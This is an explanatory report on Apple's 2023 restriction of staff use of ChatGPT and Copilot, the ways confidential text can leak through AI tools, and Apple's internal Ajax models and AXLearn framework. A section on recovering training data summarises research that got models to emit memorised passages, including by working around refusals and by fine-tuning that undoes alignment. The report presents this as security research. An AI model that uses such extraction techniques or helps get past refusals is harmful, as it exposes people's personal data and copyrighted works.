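# Apple's 2023 restriction on employee use of ChatGPT and its internal chatbot "Apple GPT"

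## What the 2023 reports say Apple restricted

On 18 May 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that Apple had restricted employees' use of ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot and other external AI tools because it feared staff would leak confidential data through them. Two months later Bloomberg reported that Apple had built an internal chatbot, which some of its engineers called "Apple GPT". Apple announced neither the restriction nor the chatbot, and most public information about them comes from a leaked document and unnamed insiders.

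ChatGPT is a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. It answers questions and writes summaries, letters and computer code on request. It had 100 million users within two months, according to Fox Business' *Apple restricts employee use of ChatGPT*. It runs on a large language model, a program that can do these tasks because it was trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Software that produces text, code or images on request is called generative AI. GitHub Copilot applies the same technique to programming. According to CPO Magazine's *Wave of Employer ChatGPT Bans Continues*, it comes from GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, has been available since 2021, and completes code inside the programmer's editor in languages such as Python and Ruby.

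The models behind ChatGPT and Copilot run on servers that their providers control. An engineer who pastes a faulty function into ChatGPT therefore sends a copy of it to another company, regardless of what that company does with it. Copilot automatically sends some of the code around the cursor so that it can suggest the next line.

In the spring of 2023, OpenAI by default stored every ChatGPT conversation, used conversations to train its models and allowed moderators to inspect them, according to The Verge's *Apple restricts employees from using ChatGPT over fear of data leaks*. In April, OpenAI introduced a setting that let users turn off their chat history, but it still kept those conversations for 30 days to check them for abuse. OpenAI did not train on data sent by businesses that built their own software on its models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Apple reportedly bans some employees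 from using ChatGPT* (2023). The worry was mostly about employees using the public version of ChatGPT in a browser.

Apple had more reason than most companies to worry, because it guards unreleased products closely and punishes staff who talk about them. In a leaked 2018 memo to employees, Apple wrote that it had "caught 29 leakers" the year before and that 12 of them had been arrested (Fortune, 2018). It also complained about a leak from an internal meeting at which Craig Federighi, its head of software engineering, had told staff that some planned iPhone features would be late. Since Apple threatened legal action over leaks like this, it was unlikely to be comfortable with engineers sending its source code to OpenAI, which Microsoft backs.

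### The Wall Street Journal's report

The Journal's reporters relied on one internal Apple document they had seen and on people familiar with the matter. Dugar's *Apple restricts use of OpenAI's ChatGPT for employees* summarised their findings for Reuters the same day. Apple had restricted ChatGPT and other outside AI tools while it developed similar technology. It was concerned that employees using the tools would leak confidential data, and it had also advised them not to use Copilot. Apple, OpenAI and Microsoft did not respond to Reuters. Apple neither confirmed nor denied the story to any outlet that covered it.

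The Journal wrote that the restriction applied to "some employees". CIO Dive and SiliconANGLE kept that qualification, as did Gordon (2023), who wrote "some workers" in *Apple clamps down on employees using ChatGPT*. Other reports, including Reuters' summary, omitted it. MacRumors' *Apple Bans Employees From Using ChatGPT Amid Its Own AI Efforts* and 9to5Mac's *Apple bans its employees from using ChatGPT and other generative AI platforms* described a general ban in their headlines. ITPro's *Apple staff restricted from using ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot* called the restriction a "blanket ban", and InformationWeek's *Apple Slices Internal ChatGPT Use Over Security Worries* said it applied to "employees globally".

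Coverage also made other details stronger. Gizmodo's *Apple Warns Employees to Stay Away From ChatGPT* referred to "internal documents" instead of a single document. The advice against Copilot was reported as a prohibition. TechRadar's *Apple doesn't want its employees to use ChatGPT* added Google's chatbot Bard to the list of tools, although Reuters' summary names only ChatGPT and Copilot. None of these outlets cited its own source for the stronger version. On this point, eleven of a dozen articles about a ban at Apple paraphrase the other one, so they cannot corroborate it.

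The remark about "similar technology" was even more open to interpretation. SiliconANGLE and ITPro both took the Journal to mean a tool for Apple's own staff that would replace the ones the company had just restricted. MacRumors was more cautious, noting that the Journal gave no details of Apple's AI work except that it was led by John Giannandrea, whom Apple had hired from Google in 2018. "Similar technology" could equally have meant a product for customers, or research with no settled use. CPO Magazine suggested that Apple restricted the tools to keep its AI research from competitors. That is plausible, given Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, but the Journal reported that Apple was concerned about leaks of confidential data in general.

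OpenAI released its official ChatGPT app for iPhone on the day of the Journal's report, as the date on OpenAI's *Introducing the ChatGPT app for iOS* (2023) confirms. Several outlets pointed out that Apple's customers could now download from its store a program that its staff were not supposed to use. The restriction was consistent with offering the app to customers, because an Apple engineer who types into it risks Apple's information, while a customer risks his own. Gordon noted that the app's opening screen carried a warning not to share sensitive information and a notice that OpenAI's trainers might review anonymised chats.

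### The age of the rule

The restriction was already in place when the Journal reported it in May 2023. That week Mark Gurman, who covers Apple for Bloomberg, wrote on Twitter that ChatGPT had been on Apple's list of restricted software "for months". The Verge, Music Business Worldwide's *Apple restricts employees from using ChatGPT (report)* and The Decoder's *Apple bans ChatGPT and Copilot, works on own language models* relayed the remark. CPO Magazine wrongly credited it to an "internal report". 9to5Mac's line that Apple employees could "no longer" use ChatGPT wrongly suggests that the rule was new.

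ChatGPT was less than six months old when the restriction was reported, so "for months" suggests the rule began between December 2022 and about March 2023. If that is right, Apple acted at roughly the same time as Amazon and the big banks, and quite possibly before the press reported in the spring that Samsung engineers had put confidential code into ChatGPT. These dates cast doubt on the many articles that imply the Samsung leak led to Apple's rule.

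Gurman's remark is useful because he is a second reporter with his own sources inside Apple, but it is a single sentence on social media, backed by no document that others have seen. It covers only ChatGPT, so it does not show when Apple gave its advice about Copilot.

### Rules at other large employers

Apple was one of many companies that restricted employee use of ChatGPT. In *Apple, Goldman Sachs, and Samsung among growing list of companies banning employees* (2023), Fortune distinguished employers that had banned or restricted ChatGPT from those that had only told staff not to enter confidential material into it. For *These companies have banned or limited ChatGPT at work* (2023), HR Brew asked the companies, and several answered.

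Several large banks barred employees from using ChatGPT in February 2023. Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Banks Are Cracking Down on AI-Powered ChatGPT* (2023) listed Bank of America, Citigroup, Deutsche Bank, Goldman Sachs and Wells Fargo among them. JPMorgan Chase had barred it in the same week. Fortune (2023) reported that JPMorgan's rule was part of its standard controls on other companies' software and was not prompted by any particular event. CBS News' *JPMorgan Chase bars employees from using ChatGPT* cited an unnamed source for the restriction, and the bank declined to comment, but by May a spokesperson had confirmed it to HR Brew. Banks also had a motive that Apple lacked, because American regulators had fined financial firms more than $2 billion for failing to monitor staff who did business over unauthorised messaging apps such as WhatsApp. Bank of America added ChatGPT to its routine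 reminder about such apps.

The telecommunications company Verizon comes closer to Apple's situation. In mid-February it told employees they could not access ChatGPT from its corporate systems, because it risked losing control of customer information and source code. Contracts gave companies like this another reason for caution. Debevoise's *Does your company need a ChatGPT policy* (2023) points out that a business may have promised customers not to pass their data to third parties, or to use it only for agreed purposes, and that an employee who types that data into ChatGPT may break those promises.

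Amazon was less strict. In January, after staff asked on an internal channel whether they could use ChatGPT at work, a company lawyer told them not to give it any confidential information, including code they were working on. She said she had already seen ChatGPT answers that closely matched existing Amazon material, according to Business Insider's *Amazon warns employees not to share confidential information with ChatGPT* (2023). Employees who opened the site on a work device saw a warning that Amazon's security team might not have approved it. They could dismiss the warning by clicking "Acknowledge", and some kept using ChatGPT to improve internal code.

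| Employer | Rule in early 2023 | Evidence for the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Access blocked or use prohibited** | | |
| JPMorgan Chase | Restricted ChatGPT under its standard software controls | Unnamed insiders in February; a spokesperson confirmed it to HR Brew in May |
| Deutsche Bank | Blocked the website while it studied safe uses | Unnamed insiders, to Bloomberg, in February; a spokesperson confirmed it to HR Brew in May |
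| Bank of America | Prohibited business use | Unnamed insiders, to Bloomberg |
| Verizon | Blocked ChatGPT on corporate systems | Company message to employees |
| Northrop Grumman | Blocked such tools until it had vetted them | Company statement to the Journal |
| Calix | Prohibited ChatGPT on all company devices | Chief executive, on LinkedIn |
| **Use allowed, with limits** | | |
| Amazon | Warned staff not to enter confidential information | Leaked messages, then a spokesperson |
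| Accenture | Barred generative AI for coding; required permission to enter company or client data | Spokesperson, to HR Brew |
| PwC Australia | Encouraged personal experiments; barred firm and client data | Internal newsletter |
| **Unclear** | | |
| Apple | Restricted ChatGPT and other outside AI tools for some staff; advised against Copilot | One leaked document and unnamed insiders |

Most of the prohibitions were provisional. Deutsche Bank told HR Brew that it blocked the tool to prevent data leakage, not to judge its usefulness, and Northrop Grumman left open what it would do after vetting. Calix, a telecommunications firm, was unusual in naming an incident when it announced its rule in April; its chief executive cited the leak at Samsung. Samsung prohibited generative AI tools in early May.

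Amazon's case is a reason to distrust the word "ban" in the coverage of Apple. Gizmodo called Amazon one of the first big technology companies to ban ChatGPT, and CPO Magazine included it in a list of bans. But an Amazon public relations manager told HR Brew that employees were allowed to use ChatGPT and other generative AI tools. HR Brew changed its headline from "banned" to "banned or limited" after it found that some companies on its list had not imposed a ban. Apple did not answer HR Brew's questions, so HR Brew could not check Apple's entry in the same way.

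My best guess is that Apple's restriction was a block, but the evidence is thin. Gurman mentioned a list of restricted software, which sounds much like the lists the banks kept.

### The missing document

"Restricted" could mean that Apple barred employees from opening ChatGPT or only from entering confidential data into it. The document's wording would clarify which, but nobody outside Apple and the Journal is known to have read it. The reports also do not identify the "some employees" affected, who might have been a few teams working on unreleased products or most of the engineering staff.

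It is also unclear from the 2023 reports whether Apple allowed exceptions. People building a competing chatbot normally want to try the existing ones, and later reports of a corporate trial of OpenAI's technology at Apple suggest that the company allowed at least some use. CPO Magazine wrote that the rule covered "work devices", without giving a source. Verizon blocked access to ChatGPT from its systems, while Amazon relied on a warning that employees could dismiss. Apple could have enforced its rule in either way, or relied on employees to comply because they had good reason to fear being caught.

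None of the reports describes a leak of Apple's data through an AI tool. The restriction does not imply that one occurred, since JPMorgan also restricted ChatGPT without any incident prompting it.

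## Incidents and experiments on leaks through AI tools

Confidential text that an employee types into an outside AI tool can get out in five ways:

- The provider keeps it on servers that the employer does not control.
- People who work for the provider read it.
- The provider trains a model on it, and the model later reproduces it for another user.
- A software fault shows it to a stranger.
- A court orders the provider to keep it, and perhaps to hand it over.

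Retention by the provider matters most, because the employer has lost control of the text even if nobody reads it. Most of the other leaks can only happen to text the provider has kept.

### Code pasted into ChatGPT in May 2023

If an Apple engineer had pasted a faulty function into the consumer version of ChatGPT in May 2023 and asked for a fix, OpenAI could by default have kept the conversation, trained on it and let reviewers read it. The engineer could have prevented the training and limited retention to 30 days by turning off chat history, an option OpenAI had added on 25 April. Before then, users who objected to training had to fill in an opt-out form, which the law firm Proskauer had recommended to companies worried about confidentiality. The new setting was easier to use, but each user had to change it individually, so Apple could not have turned off chat history for its staff. The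 Decoder noted that users could not recover chats they had held with history off.

OpenAI said in April that it was working on a subscription for businesses. It launched one on 28 August, more than three months after the Journal reported Apple's restriction. In *Introducing ChatGPT Enterprise* (2023), OpenAI promised not to train on customers' data, to encrypt their conversations and to give employers a console for managing accounts.

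GitHub already offered companies stricter terms for Copilot. According to GitHub's *Your AI pair programmer*, as of June 2023, the business version did not retain prompts (the code and other context Copilot sends from the open file) or suggestions. For individual subscribers, GitHub retained both if the user had enabled telemetry (the collection of usage data). Named GitHub staff and the Microsoft and OpenAI staff who worked on Copilot could then see the code.

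| Service in 2023 | Does the provider keep the code? | May it train on the code? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, default settings | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT, history off | For 30 days | No |
| ChatGPT Enterprise, from August | Yes, encrypted | No |
| Copilot for Individuals, telemetry on | Yes | GitHub reserved it for "product improvements" |
| Copilot for Individuals, telemetry off | No | No |
| Copilot for Business | No | No |

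If GitHub's June terms already applied in May, retention does not explain why Apple advised staff against every version of Copilot. Apple may not have wanted its code to pass through Microsoft's servers at all, or it may have been thinking of engineers with personal subscriptions.

Under these terms, reviewers could read an engineer's code, but the terms don't show that any reviewer did. A CPO Magazine article raised concerns about poorly vetted contractors but cited no case in which one had leaked anything. Human review therefore created a risk of leaks in May 2023, but no known leak came from it.

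Terms for individual users have since come to allow more training on their data. The study *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) examined 28 policy documents from six chatbot developers and found that all six train on users' chats. Until September 2025, one of the six, Anthropic, had asked users to opt in. Since 24 April 2026, GitHub has trained on individual subscribers' Copilot data unless they opt out. That data includes snippets Copilot handles while someone works in a private repository, although GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) rules out training on the repository's stored contents. The change doesn't apply to business customers, but employers now face a greater risk than in 2023 when employees use personal accounts for work.

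### Samsung's three uploads

The best-known corporate case occurred at Samsung, which had banned ChatGPT to prevent such leaks before its semiconductor division let staff use it. Less than 20 days after the division allowed it, the division had identified three cases in which employees had entered confidential material, Jeong (2023) reported in *Concerns turned into reality* for Economist Korea. Fox Business' *Samsung employees reportedly leaked sensitive info on ChatGPT by accident* relayed the details. One employee asked ChatGPT to fix an error in source code for measuring the plant's equipment. Another asked it to optimise a program that identified defective equipment. A third uploaded a recording of a meeting to get minutes.

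Accounts of Samsung's first response differ. Tom's Hardware wrote that Samsung limited each question to 1,024 bytes, or roughly 25 lines of code, and planned its own chatbot. Jo (2023), in *Samsung bans AI chatbots after leak*, wrote that Samsung immediately told the division's staff to stop using such tools. Gurman's *Samsung bans employees from using AI after spotting ChatGPT data leak* (2023), published by Bloomberg, describes the 1 May memo that imposed a wider ban. The ban covered generative AI on company computers, tablets and phones and on internal networks, and offenders risked dismissal. Samsung said the ban would last until it found a secure way to use the tools. According to Jo, the memo went to the division that makes phones and appliances, not to the chip division where the uploads had occurred.

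In its memo, Samsung warned that data on outside servers is hard to retrieve and delete, and that other users might end up seeing it. Samsung could not take back the code once it had reached OpenAI. Nobody has shown that other users saw the code, and Jo wrote that it was unclear whether the information had reached anyone else. Jeong wrote that the code had been entered as "learning data for American companies", but although OpenAI's terms allowed it to train on the code, it is unknown whether it did.

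The Samsung case is still good evidence for Apple's fear. Samsung's engineers were trying to fix bugs and write up a meeting, and ChatGPT was good at both. They were not obviously careless with secrets. Apple's engineers had the same reasons to use it.

### The ChatGPT fault of 20 March 2023

On 20 March 2023 a bug let some ChatGPT users see other people's data. OpenAI traced it to an open-source library that its servers used to fetch user information from a cache, a store of frequently needed data. The servers shared a pool of connections to this cache. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the reply, the reply stayed in the connection, and the next request on that connection could receive it. Usually this only caused an error, but sometimes the leftover reply matched the type of data requested, and ChatGPT showed one user's data to another. The bug had been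 rare, but it appeared more often after OpenAI made a change at 1 a.m. Pacific time that sharply increased the number of cancelled requests.

Some users saw the titles of strangers' chats. The bug may also have exposed the names, email addresses, payment addresses and last four card digits of 1.2% of the paying subscribers active during a nine-hour window. OpenAI believed that other people had actually seen the data of extremely few users.

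ITPro wrote that users could view other people's "conversation history", but OpenAI said only that titles were visible and that the first message of a new conversation might have been, if both users were active at about the same time. This could have exposed the code of the engineer in the example, since it would have been in the first message. The bug showed that a stranger could see parts of another user's account, possibly including pasted text. Turning off training would not have helped, because the bug was unrelated to training.

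### Recovering training data from models

CPO Magazine wrote that the biggest risk might be that ChatGPT would "spit out" one company's secrets in answer to somebody else's question. For that to happen, OpenAI would have to train on the text, and the model would have to memorise it and repeat it in a reply to another user. The magazine added that studies had already documented attacks that prompt chatbots to reveal confidential information. In 2021, researchers recovered 600 passages of training data from GPT-2, an older OpenAI model.

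In November 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported a much larger result for ChatGPT itself in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. They spent $200 on queries to the model behind ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages of its training data, the longest over 4,000 characters. The model had looked safe under ordinary attempts, when only 0.02% of its output belonged to long copied passages. The researchers then found a way to make it stop responding like a chatbot, and it emitted training data 150 times as often. Of the outputs they checked for personal information, 16.9% contained memorised details such as phone numbers and email addresses. They discovered the flaw on 11 July and told OpenAI on 30 August, so Apple could not have known of it when it set its rule.

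The experiment did not test whether ChatGPT would reproduce what its users had typed. Nasr and colleagues confirmed that a passage came from the training data by finding it in nine terabytes of public web text. If ChatGPT had emitted a function from Samsung's factory software, they would not have counted it, because it would have matched nothing in that text. Models are also much more likely to reproduce text that occurs many times in their training data. A function that one engineer pasted once is therefore unlikely to be reproduced, but the likelihood rises if a whole team pastes the same file every day.

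Later experiments recovered far longer texts. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues gave four commercial models the opening words of books and tried to obtain the rest, as reported in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). They got 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel, nearly word for word, from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 produced 4% and then refused to continue. The researchers had to work around refusals by Claude and GPT-4.1, but Gemini and Grok complied without this. Most of their attempts on eleven books in copyright recovered 10% or less.

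A model that refuses to reproduce a text may still contain it. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, which means they trained the finished models a little further, using examples of plot summaries expanded into full text. Given only summaries of other books, the models then reproduced up to 85–90% of some of those books, and the longest runs exceeded 460 words. GPT-4o without the extra training never produced a run longer than 26 words. Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone led the models to reproduce passages by more than 30 unrelated authors, while fine-tuning on machine-written stories led them to reproduce very little. Customers can fine-tune GPT-4o and Gemini through the providers' ordinary paid services, so this attack does not need an insider.

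Some of these percentages are weaker evidence of memorization than they appear. Liu and colleagues counted any matching run of five words or more, and about three quarters of the matched words in their main test were in runs of five to nine words. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) showed that short matches can mislead because a capable model can guess a predictable phrase it has never seen. The paper compared Wikipedia passages from a model's training data with similar passages written later. The model correctly completed ten-token endings (a token is a word or part of one) for the later passages about 24% as often as for the training passages. But guessing cannot explain the long runs, such as those of more than 50 words in which GPT-4o reproduced 69% of the children's novel *Coraline*.

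The nearest thing to a corporate case is the Amazon lawyer's remark in January 2023 that ChatGPT's answers closely matched internal material, but it also lacks this comparison. Code that solves a common problem tends to look alike, whoever writes it. ChatGPT was also only two months old and had a stated knowledge cutoff of September 2021, so the match probably did not come from anything Amazon's staff had typed into it.

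Nobody has publicly recovered a company's pasted secrets from a model. Research has made the last two steps, memorisation and extraction, much more plausible than they were in May 2023. But the books extracted most successfully are famous ones with many copies in circulation, and the attackers knew what they were looking for. Someone looking for the code of an unreleased Apple product would have to guess how it began and then recognise the real code among plausible versions invented by the model.

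### The 2025 preservation order

In 2025 a court ordered OpenAI to keep chats it had promised to delete. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. Magistrate judge Ona Wang wanted to find out whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). Willison (2025) pointed out that her order of 13 May also covered temporary chats and answers that OpenAI served to businesses through its API. OpenAI had previously kept those for 30 days.

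Whether users were affected depended on their subscription. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) listed the free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT as covered. ChatGPT Enterprise was exempt, as were business customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, under which OpenAI never stores their prompts or the answers.

OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025 under the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) from the US District Court for the Southern District of New York. OpenAI still had to keep the chats it had already saved, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and to continue preserving chats from accounts linked to certain websites. In October, OpenAI said that only a small legal and security team could access the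 stored data and that it was not handing the data over then. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had offered the Times a sample of 20 million chats in a related dispute over stored chats, while the newspaper wanted 120 million.

The order showed that a court can override a provider's promise to delete chats. It came too late to preserve any chat that an Apple engineer had deleted in 2023. No company is known to have lost a secret through the order, but OpenAI stored text that employees entered into consumer ChatGPT in the summer of 2025 because of a lawsuit in which their employers had no part.

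### Contracts and private hosting

A contract that forbids training on customer data prevents leaks through training-data extraction, provided that the AI company complies. OpenAI (2026) makes this promise by default to all its business customers. A ban on training does not prevent retention. In 2025, OpenAI had to preserve Team customers' data even though it did not train on it by default. Zero data retention offers more protection because it leaves no stored text for reviewers to read or a court to preserve. Neither kind of contract can rule out a software fault while the service is handling the text.

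With private hosting, a company runs the model on servers it controls, so the model's developer never receives the text. The remaining risks of exposure come from the company's own bugs, staff and lawsuits. Apple later chose private hosting for some outside models.

In May 2023 OpenAI did not yet sell a version of ChatGPT for companies, and Gordon reported that Microsoft was still working on a private one. Restricting the consumer version was a reasonable response to documented risks, even leaving aside the risk of extraction. From late August, Apple could have bought ChatGPT on much safer terms, so fear of leaks is a weaker explanation for any restriction that still covered every version after that.

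## Ajax and Apple GPT: insider reports checked against published code and papers

While Apple was restricting outside chatbots, some of its staff were using an internal one. Press reports about it often confuse frameworks, models, and chatbots. A framework is a set of tools for building and training models. A model is the large set of numbers, called parameters, that training produces and a computer uses to turn a prompt into an answer. A chatbot is an application that passes a user's question to a model and displays the reply. For example, GPT-3.5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a chatbot that originally ran on it.

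### Bloomberg's report of July 2023

Bloomberg published its report on 19 July 2023, and IBJ reprinted it as *Apple tests ‘Apple GPT,’ develops generative AI tools*. Bloomberg relied on unnamed people with knowledge of the work, and Apple declined to comment. Bloomberg described Ajax as a framework and reported that some engineers called a chatbot "Apple GPT".

Apple created Ajax in 2022 to unify its machine-learning work, according to Bloomberg's sources. SiliconANGLE's *Apple built ‘Apple GPT’ chatbot using internal AI development framework* (2023) suggested that Apple may have asked its engineers to use Ajax instead of several overlapping tools. Apple built Ajax on JAX, Google's open-source library for numerical computing and machine learning, and ran it on Google Cloud. It had already used Ajax to improve search, Siri and Maps, and was using it to create large language models.

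A "tiny engineering team" made the chatbot as an experiment at the end of 2022, around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT. Apple halted the rollout over security concerns about generative AI, but later extended it to more employees, who needed special approval. They used the chatbot to help prototype products, summarise text and answer questions based on its training data. Apple had no plans to release the chatbot and did not let employees use its output to develop features for customers. The chatbot was a bare web application, and employees described it as essentially a copy of ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing AI, with no new features or technology.

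Apple also ran a corporate trial of OpenAI's technology around the time it began developing its own tools, and considered signing a larger contract. Bloomberg did not report how many people took part, what they tested or why Apple had not signed.

Apple's shares rose by as much as 2.3% after the report, to a record $198.23, while Microsoft's fell about 1%. Investors evidently wanted Apple to have a competitor to ChatGPT, but according to the same report, the chatbot was a copy with no release planned.

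A few days later, Gurman wrote in a newsletter that "Apple GPT" was not an official name and that Apple was considering using a language model to support AppleCare, its customer support service, according to The Decoder's *Apple already uses Apple GPT internally* (2023).

### Later reports of "Ajax GPT"

In September 2023 the technology news site The Information reported that Apple was spending millions of dollars a day on computing for AI. According to the report's opening paragraphs, quoted in Slashdot's *Apple Boosts Spending To Develop Conversational AI*, Giannandrea authorised Apple's language-model team in about 2019. The team had 16 members and, according to DatacenterDynamics, was led by Ruoming Pang, who had joined Apple in 2021 after 15 years at Google. The team had also developed a chatbot that could talk to AppleCare customers, which fits Gurman's account.

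The Information called Apple's most powerful model "Ajax GPT". It had more than 200 billion parameters and was for internal use only, according to The Decoder's *Apple spends millions of dollars a day on AI training*. The Decoder wrote that the model was "said to be" more powerful than GPT-3.5. DatacenterDynamics attributed that view of the unreleased model to Apple, as relayed by insiders. OpenAI had already released stronger models than GPT-3.5 by then.

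Stronger evidence for the name came in January 2024 from Apple's own software. 9to5Mac's *iOS 17.4* described code in a test version of the iPhone's operating system that referred to two versions of "AjaxGPT", one running on the device and one elsewhere. The code also referred to ChatGPT and Google's open model FLAN-T5. A component called SiriSummarization sent requests to OpenAI's service with instructions such as "please summarize". 9to5Mac concluded that Apple was comparing its own models' answers with ChatGPT's. The code confirms that Apple had models called AjaxGPT but doesn't show how large or good they were.

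Other outlets added to the confusion over names. Techzine's *‘Apple tests Apple GPT’* called Ajax an "LLM model" while summarising Bloomberg, which had called it a framework. Apple published AXLearn, a library for training models, but Tech Newsday's *Apple open source 200B parameter LLM code* (2023) reported that the company had published the code of Ajax GPT.

| Source | Name | What it refers to |
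|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg, July 2023 | Ajax | A framework |
| Bloomberg, July 2023 | Apple GPT | A chatbot |
| Techzine | Ajax | A model |
| The Information, in DatacenterDynamics' summary | Ajax GPT | A model |
| The Information, in DatacenterDynamics' summary | AXLearn | A framework for training Ajax GPT |
| 9to5Mac, January 2024 | AjaxGPT | Two models |

### How AXLearn works

Apple put AXLearn's code on GitHub in July 2023, according to iMore's *Apple is spending "millions of dollars a day" on ChatGPT competitor*. RepositoryStats' *apple / axlearn* lists 25 February 2023 as the repository's creation date. Both dates can be correct if Apple kept the repository private at first.

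Lee, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *AXLearn*, explain how Apple's engineers use the library to train a model:

1. An engineer writes a configuration, which describes the training job as a tree of modules. The trainer is at the root. Its branches include the model, the input data and the method for adjusting the model's parameters. The model branches further into layers.
2. AXLearn turns the configuration into a JAX program suited to the chosen chips. It decides how to divide the model among them and which intermediate results to store. Recalculating the others takes time but saves memory.
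3. XLA, a compiler that JAX uses, translates the program into instructions for the chips. Engineers can try this step on an ordinary computer first and find out whether the model would run out of memory.
4. AXLearn starts the job and monitors it. It regularly saves the state of the training, and if a machine fails, it can substitute a spare and resume from a saved state.

The last step matters because hardware often fails in jobs that use thousands of chips. In one job on 32,768 of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, Apple lost 21 minutes of training to a failure. That included the time to replace the hardware and reload the model, and the work done since the last save.

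According to Lee and colleagues, AXLearn's main advantage is that engineers can replace one module without rewriting those around it. For example, about ten lines of code can replace every feed-forward layer in a model's configuration with a mixture-of-experts layer, which contains many small networks and uses only a few of them for each token. Apple has used the same lines in more than 1,000 experiments. Lee and colleagues estimate that the approach of DeepSpeed, a rival library, would have required changing over 4,000 lines of Apple's code.

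Apple's engineers compared AXLearn with rival systems by how many existing lines of code must change to add a new feature. If a codebase has *N* modules and the feature comes in *M* variants, that number grows in proportion to *N* × *M* in most of the rival systems they studied, but stays constant in AXLearn however large the codebase becomes. The engineers chose this measure and applied it to their own product, but their reasoning is easy to check against the published code.

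AXLearn also runs on Nvidia's graphics chips and Amazon's Trainium chips, so Apple doesn't depend on a single supplier. This flexibility makes it less efficient on Nvidia chips. When Lee and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on them, AXLearn used 40.0% of the chips' theoretical capacity, while Nvidia's specialised Megatron-LM used 47.2%. On Google's chips, AXLearn reached 68.0%, slightly ahead of Google's own MaxText.

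### Whether Ajax is AXLearn

No source identifies Ajax with AXLearn. Apple's GitHub description, *The AXLearn Library for Deep Learning*, does not mention Ajax. DatacenterDynamics comes closest, stating that Apple developed AXLearn to train Ajax GPT. If that is right, AXLearn did the job that Bloomberg attributed to Ajax.

Apple built both Ajax and AXLearn on JAX and used both on Google's cloud. Bloomberg reported that Apple used Ajax for search, Siri and Maps as well as language models, and AXLearn's description similarly lists language, vision and speech among its uses. Pang, whom DatacenterDynamics named as head of the language-model team, is the AXLearn paper's corresponding author.

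The dates match less closely. Bloomberg put the creation of Ajax in 2022, but Lee and colleagues write that AXLearn began in late 2021 with a small team using the PyTorch library. The team moved to JAX and XLA after Google researchers published GSPMD, a method for automatically dividing a model among many chips, in late 2021. Bloomberg's sources may have dated Ajax from that switch. Or Ajax may have been a wider internal platform that included AXLearn along with data and software that Apple never published.

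Ajax was therefore probably AXLearn or something built around it. This is an inference, but Bloomberg's technical claims don't depend on it. Apple's papers confirm that the company trained large models with a JAX framework on Google's cloud. Google has also confirmed the use of JAX in *Building production AI on Google Cloud TPUs with JAX* (Iyer and Kilaru, 2025), which names Apple among the companies that use it to build foundation models, the general-purpose models behind many AI products.

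### Apple's published models

Bloomberg's sources had expected a significant AI announcement in 2024, and that June Apple introduced Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for its devices. Apple (2024) wrote that it had trained the underlying models with AXLearn. In July, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (Gunter, Wang and colleagues, 2024) described a small model that runs on the device and a larger one that runs on Apple's servers.

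To make the device model, Apple trained a model with 6.4 billion parameters and cut it down to about 3 billion. It then trained this smaller model partly to imitate the answers of a larger one. Apple trained the server model from scratch on 6.3 trillion tokens, then trained both models further on data with more mathematics and code. It later replaced the server model with a mixture-of-experts design trained on 13.4 trillion tokens (Apple, 2025).

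| Apple's models | On the device | On servers | Google chips used for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 3 billion parameters | One model, size not given | 8,192 TPU v4 for the server model; 2,048 TPU v5p for the device model |
| 2025 | About 3 billion parameters | One model, size not given | 8,192 TPU v5p for the server model |
| 2026 | 3 billion and 20 billion parameters | Three models | TPUs for the strongest server model |

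Google's role grew in the third generation of models, which Apple announced in June 2026. In 2024 and 2025, Google had supplied chips and the library underlying AXLearn. Apple described all five of the 2026 models as "custom-built in collaboration with Google", and MacRumors' *Apple Reveals New AI Architecture Built Around Google Gemini Models* (2026) reported that they used the technology behind Google's Gemini models. Accounts differ on how far Google was involved in the two on-device models. iThome's *蘋果借力Google開發第三代基礎AI模型* reported that Apple had built both itself, whereas Simon (2026), in *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, quotes Apple's phrase about collaboration for the larger one and found that Apple had disclosed little else about it. The 2026 models are therefore poor evidence of what Apple could build alone in 2023.

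None of these publications confirms that Ajax GPT had more than 200 billion parameters. Lee and colleagues tested AXLearn on two "production models" with 70 billion and 150 billion parameters, but did not identify the products that used them. According to its GitHub description, AXLearn can train models with "up to hundreds of billions of parameters".

The reported size of 200 billion parameters comes only from insiders, but it is plausible because Apple's later hardware could have trained a model that large. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so a model that used all 200 billion parameters on every token would need about 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations to learn from 6.3 trillion tokens. Apple's 8,192 TPU v4 chips ran at about 52% of their peak speed of 275 trillion operations a second per chip. At that rate, they would finish in about 75 days.

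Apple's claim to have beaten GPT-3.5 is also hard to check. In 2024 Apple reported that human graders had compared its server model favorably with GPT-3.5, but Apple ran the comparison itself, and the model was newer than the Ajax GPT of September 2023. The two may be related, since the iOS 17.4 code referred to device and remote versions of AjaxGPT five months before Apple announced its device and server models. But Apple has not said whether the later models descend from AjaxGPT.

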